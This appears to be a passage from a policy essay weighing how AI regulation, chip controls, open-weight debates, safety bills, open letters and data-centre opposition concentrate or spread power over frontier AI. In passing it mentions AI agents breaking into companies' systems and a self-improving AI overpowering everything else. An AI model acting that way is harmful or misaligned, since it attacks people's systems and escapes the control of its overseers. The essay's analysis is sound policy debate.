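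In the earlier formula for the open-closed lag, chip controls raise R, the leader's advantage in computing, and a crackdown on distillation lowers e, the follower's saving from learning from the leader. If computing grows tenfold a year, the lag is

- R = 10, e = 3: 6 months
- R = 30, e = 3: 12 months
- R = 30, e = 1: 18 months

These numbers are invented, and no crackdown could reduce e to 1, because followers also learn from published research. But the two measures reinforce each other. They would concentrate frontier AI in the United States and its allies to prevent a concentration that Amodei considers worse. They would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

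In his manifesto for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg also supports chip controls, but he wants the law to protect distillation. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* points out that both positions suit Meta, because chip controls hold back its Chinese rivals and distillation would let it learn from the leading American developers. The Platformer writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

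A ban on Chinese open-weight models would instead restrict what Americans may use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* describes reports in July that the Trump administration was reviving a push for one. At that point there was no federal ban on private use, and earlier restrictions had mostly covered government devices. In their September advisory, the security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, but an advisory has no legal force.

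Zuckerberg and Amodei both oppose such a ban. Amodei argues that it would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who wouldn't obey it. By Raschka's December figures, American businesses limited to American open models would be 177 days behind the frontier instead of 93.

### Safety rules for large developers

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The revenue threshold is meant to keep the rules from overburdening start-ups.

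Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of revenue for a developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold, but about 0.03 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. A developer slightly below the threshold pays nothing, which gives it a reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger company. But $20 million is tiny compared with the $16 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2025, so reporting rules like New York's are unlikely to determine who can compete at the frontier.

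Some rules also use the amount of computing that went into a model. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. DeepSeek V3, one of the best open models in the world when it appeared in December 2024, had 37 billion active weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it took roughly

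6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations,

only a third of the threshold. As methods improve, more dangerous models will fall below any fixed line, but lowering the line brings in smaller developers. Anthropic's framework suggests that regulators may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

### The power to block a model

Laws that only require disclosure let developers decide whether to release a model. Many people worried about dangerous capabilities want the government to be able to stop a release. If one user in a million would try to make a biological weapon, 100 million users would include about 100 such people. A government can supervise five developers that refuse those people's requests, but it can't supervise everyone who has a copy of the model's weights.

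But supervision can entrench the five developers. They can survive delays that would ruin a newcomer, and they get to know the officials who write the rules. The government also gains influence over every important model. That influence can extend to ordering a model offline, as happened to Claude Fable 5 in June.

Two days before that order, Amodei called for mandatory audits and said the government should be able to block dangerous models, just as it grounds unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’ AI systems* (2026). Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May, so it has a lot to protect, though the rules would apply to its own models first.

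Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to face the same tests. But these tests can be harder for open models to pass, because users can remove their safeguards, while the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and refuse dangerous requests. If a capability is dangerous enough, the test could amount to a ban on open models that have it. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer.

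In its June framework, Anthropic tried to limit the regulator as well as the developers. An agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and might have to go to court first. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could license evaluators or assign them at random.

The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was much weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety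 first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would be required to weigh the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of allowing it. Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

The draft would also override, or preempt, some state laws, including New York's. One national rule is easier for a small company to follow than many state rules, but it removes the states as an independent check on the federal government and the developers. The June framework had opposed preemption unless Congress passed a rigorous federal law. By 20 October Anthropic had called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

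Two other bills compete with the draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with stricter rules for evaluators. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources thought only a third bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027.

Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's business interests, but also the fears of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had already targeted. Both explanations are plausible. A court hearing is a reasonable protection against an arbitrary order, but a case that takes months could come too late to stop a model that anyone can download.

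### Two letters in one week

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organizations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open models strengthen competition, give customers more control, and let many researchers look for flaws. They admitted that nobody can recall released weights, but said that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

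Most of the signatories had something to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out computing, and Hugging Face hosts open models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although they keep their best models closed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access would necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

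Four days later, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter warning that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this research, but did not ask for a slowdown now. The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, so OpenAI supported both letters. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3 percent of OpenAI's had signed, according to an early count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

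These employees often own shares in the leading companies, which would benefit if a slowdown kept newcomers out. But the effect depends on who has to slow down. If only the frontier developers paused for three months, open models that trail them by three months could catch up. If everybody paused, the leaders would keep their lead. If the rules exempted government laboratories, the state could pull ahead of both the frontier developers and the open models.

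Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would also risk breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. In a September letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws still asked the frontier laboratories to create a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). An exemption could make such a framework legal, but the laboratories might also use their meetings to protect themselves from competition. Supervision by officials and published terms would reduce that risk.

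*Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026), an opinion article, argues that the two letters lead to the same two-tier arrangement, in which customizable models spread through the economy while a few companies build the best models and help write the rules for them. This could happen if governments granted both requests and did nothing else.

### Is centralization the greater danger?

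Zuckerberg thinks balance of power is the foundation of safety. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, they could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He expects wide access to help in cybersecurity too, where defenders with good AI could repair every system. He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models so it can fix important systems before the public release.

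The lawyer example works because a court hears both sides before anything happens. In biology, by contrast, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. Giving everyone the same model wouldn't make the defense as fast as the attack.

Access wouldn't be equal either. Zuckerberg promises everyone a free version but would auction extra computing. A company's AI lawyer could therefore work on a case for a month while a tenant's worked for an hour. He also concedes that a self-improving AI running on a fraction of the world's computers might become more powerful than everything else combined. To prevent this, he says, companies like Meta should build enough computing capacity to keep most of it working for people.

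That answer requires Meta to become very large. PPC Land notes that the manifesto never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Zuckerberg accepts one limit on himself, which is that Meta's board will approve the company's safety criteria and check whether each new model meets them. But he controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

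Sam Altman worries that fear of losing control of AI will concentrate power. In the August interview that Wheatley reports, he described people so afraid of the risks that they think "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He wants society to steer AI instead. OpenAI would have to follow any strict new rules, and its president is a major donor to the campaign for lighter ones. Altman's warning also applies to OpenAI, which decides who may use its best models.

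In October 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would harm open models. He wrote that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". LeCun then worked for Meta, which was giving its models away. He has since founded AMI Labs, which is trying to develop an alternative to language models. Clément Delangue is the chief executive of Hugging Face, which earns money when people use open models. He told a congressional committee in 2023 that open AI spreads the economic gains to many small companies and helps outsiders check how systems work.

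LeCun's conclusion depends on his belief that language models are much less dangerous than their makers say. That belief was easier to defend in 2023 than it is after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems. But evidence of danger doesn't refute his concern about who will be in charge, because the developer of a dangerous model can still have too much power.

### Defence, limits and their weak points

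In 2023, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a middle course called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Societies would speed up work on technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. Better defenses reduce the need to watch everyone who might attempt an attack.

Strengthening defences would make any developer's open models safer, and most of that work would be worth doing anyway. But private companies have little reason to pay for protection that benefits everybody, and many technologies help both attackers and defenders. For example, a tool that finds software flaws can be used to fix them or exploit them. Defence may also take too long, as in Amodei's example of a virus.

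In 2025 Buterin suggested an emergency measure for that case. AI chips would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies, and any approval would have to apply to every chip at once. The bodies could slow AI down worldwide for a year or two, but they couldn't switch off one country's chips and spare another's, which would be the most tempting way to abuse such a power. Chipmakers would still have to build the mechanism into nearly all new hardware, and rival governments would have to trust it.

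Another possibility is decentralization within constitutional limits. People could own and direct their own AI, but a constitution would forbid some uses to everyone, including the government and the developers. It might, for example, ban mass surveillance without a warrant and prevent any single official from commanding all of a government's AI agents. Such limits are useful against institutions that courts can reach, but much weaker against an anonymous person with a downloaded model. Someone also has to interpret them, and a government that ignores its courts could ignore these limits too.

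### The towns that say no

Some of the most effective resistance to AI companies has come from local opponents of data centres, who don't regulate AI. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). The total includes delayed projects, which companies may still build at the same site or elsewhere.

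Towns can block data centres because a data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit. A developer can move a model to another continent in minutes but can't move a half-finished building. Residents who can't influence a model's training can still stop a data centre by objecting at a council meeting.

Companies have responded by offering communities money. Meta has created a $1 billion fund for American communities where it owns and operates data centres. It says that tax revenue from its project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, paid for $50,000 bonuses for teachers. A New York Times investigation of the same project, cited by Platformer, found dozens of non-disclosure agreements, up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, and no public meeting before officials announced the deal. A community has much less bargaining power if it learns of a project only after the state has agreed to it.

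Letting towns veto data centres gives them more control over their land, but it can also centralize AI. When new data centres are hard to build, existing ones become more valuable, and companies that can offer a town $1 billion have an advantage over those that can't. A town or state could avoid some of this by granting permits only if part of the computing capacity is reserved for local universities and small firms, much as some cities require developers to include affordable flats.
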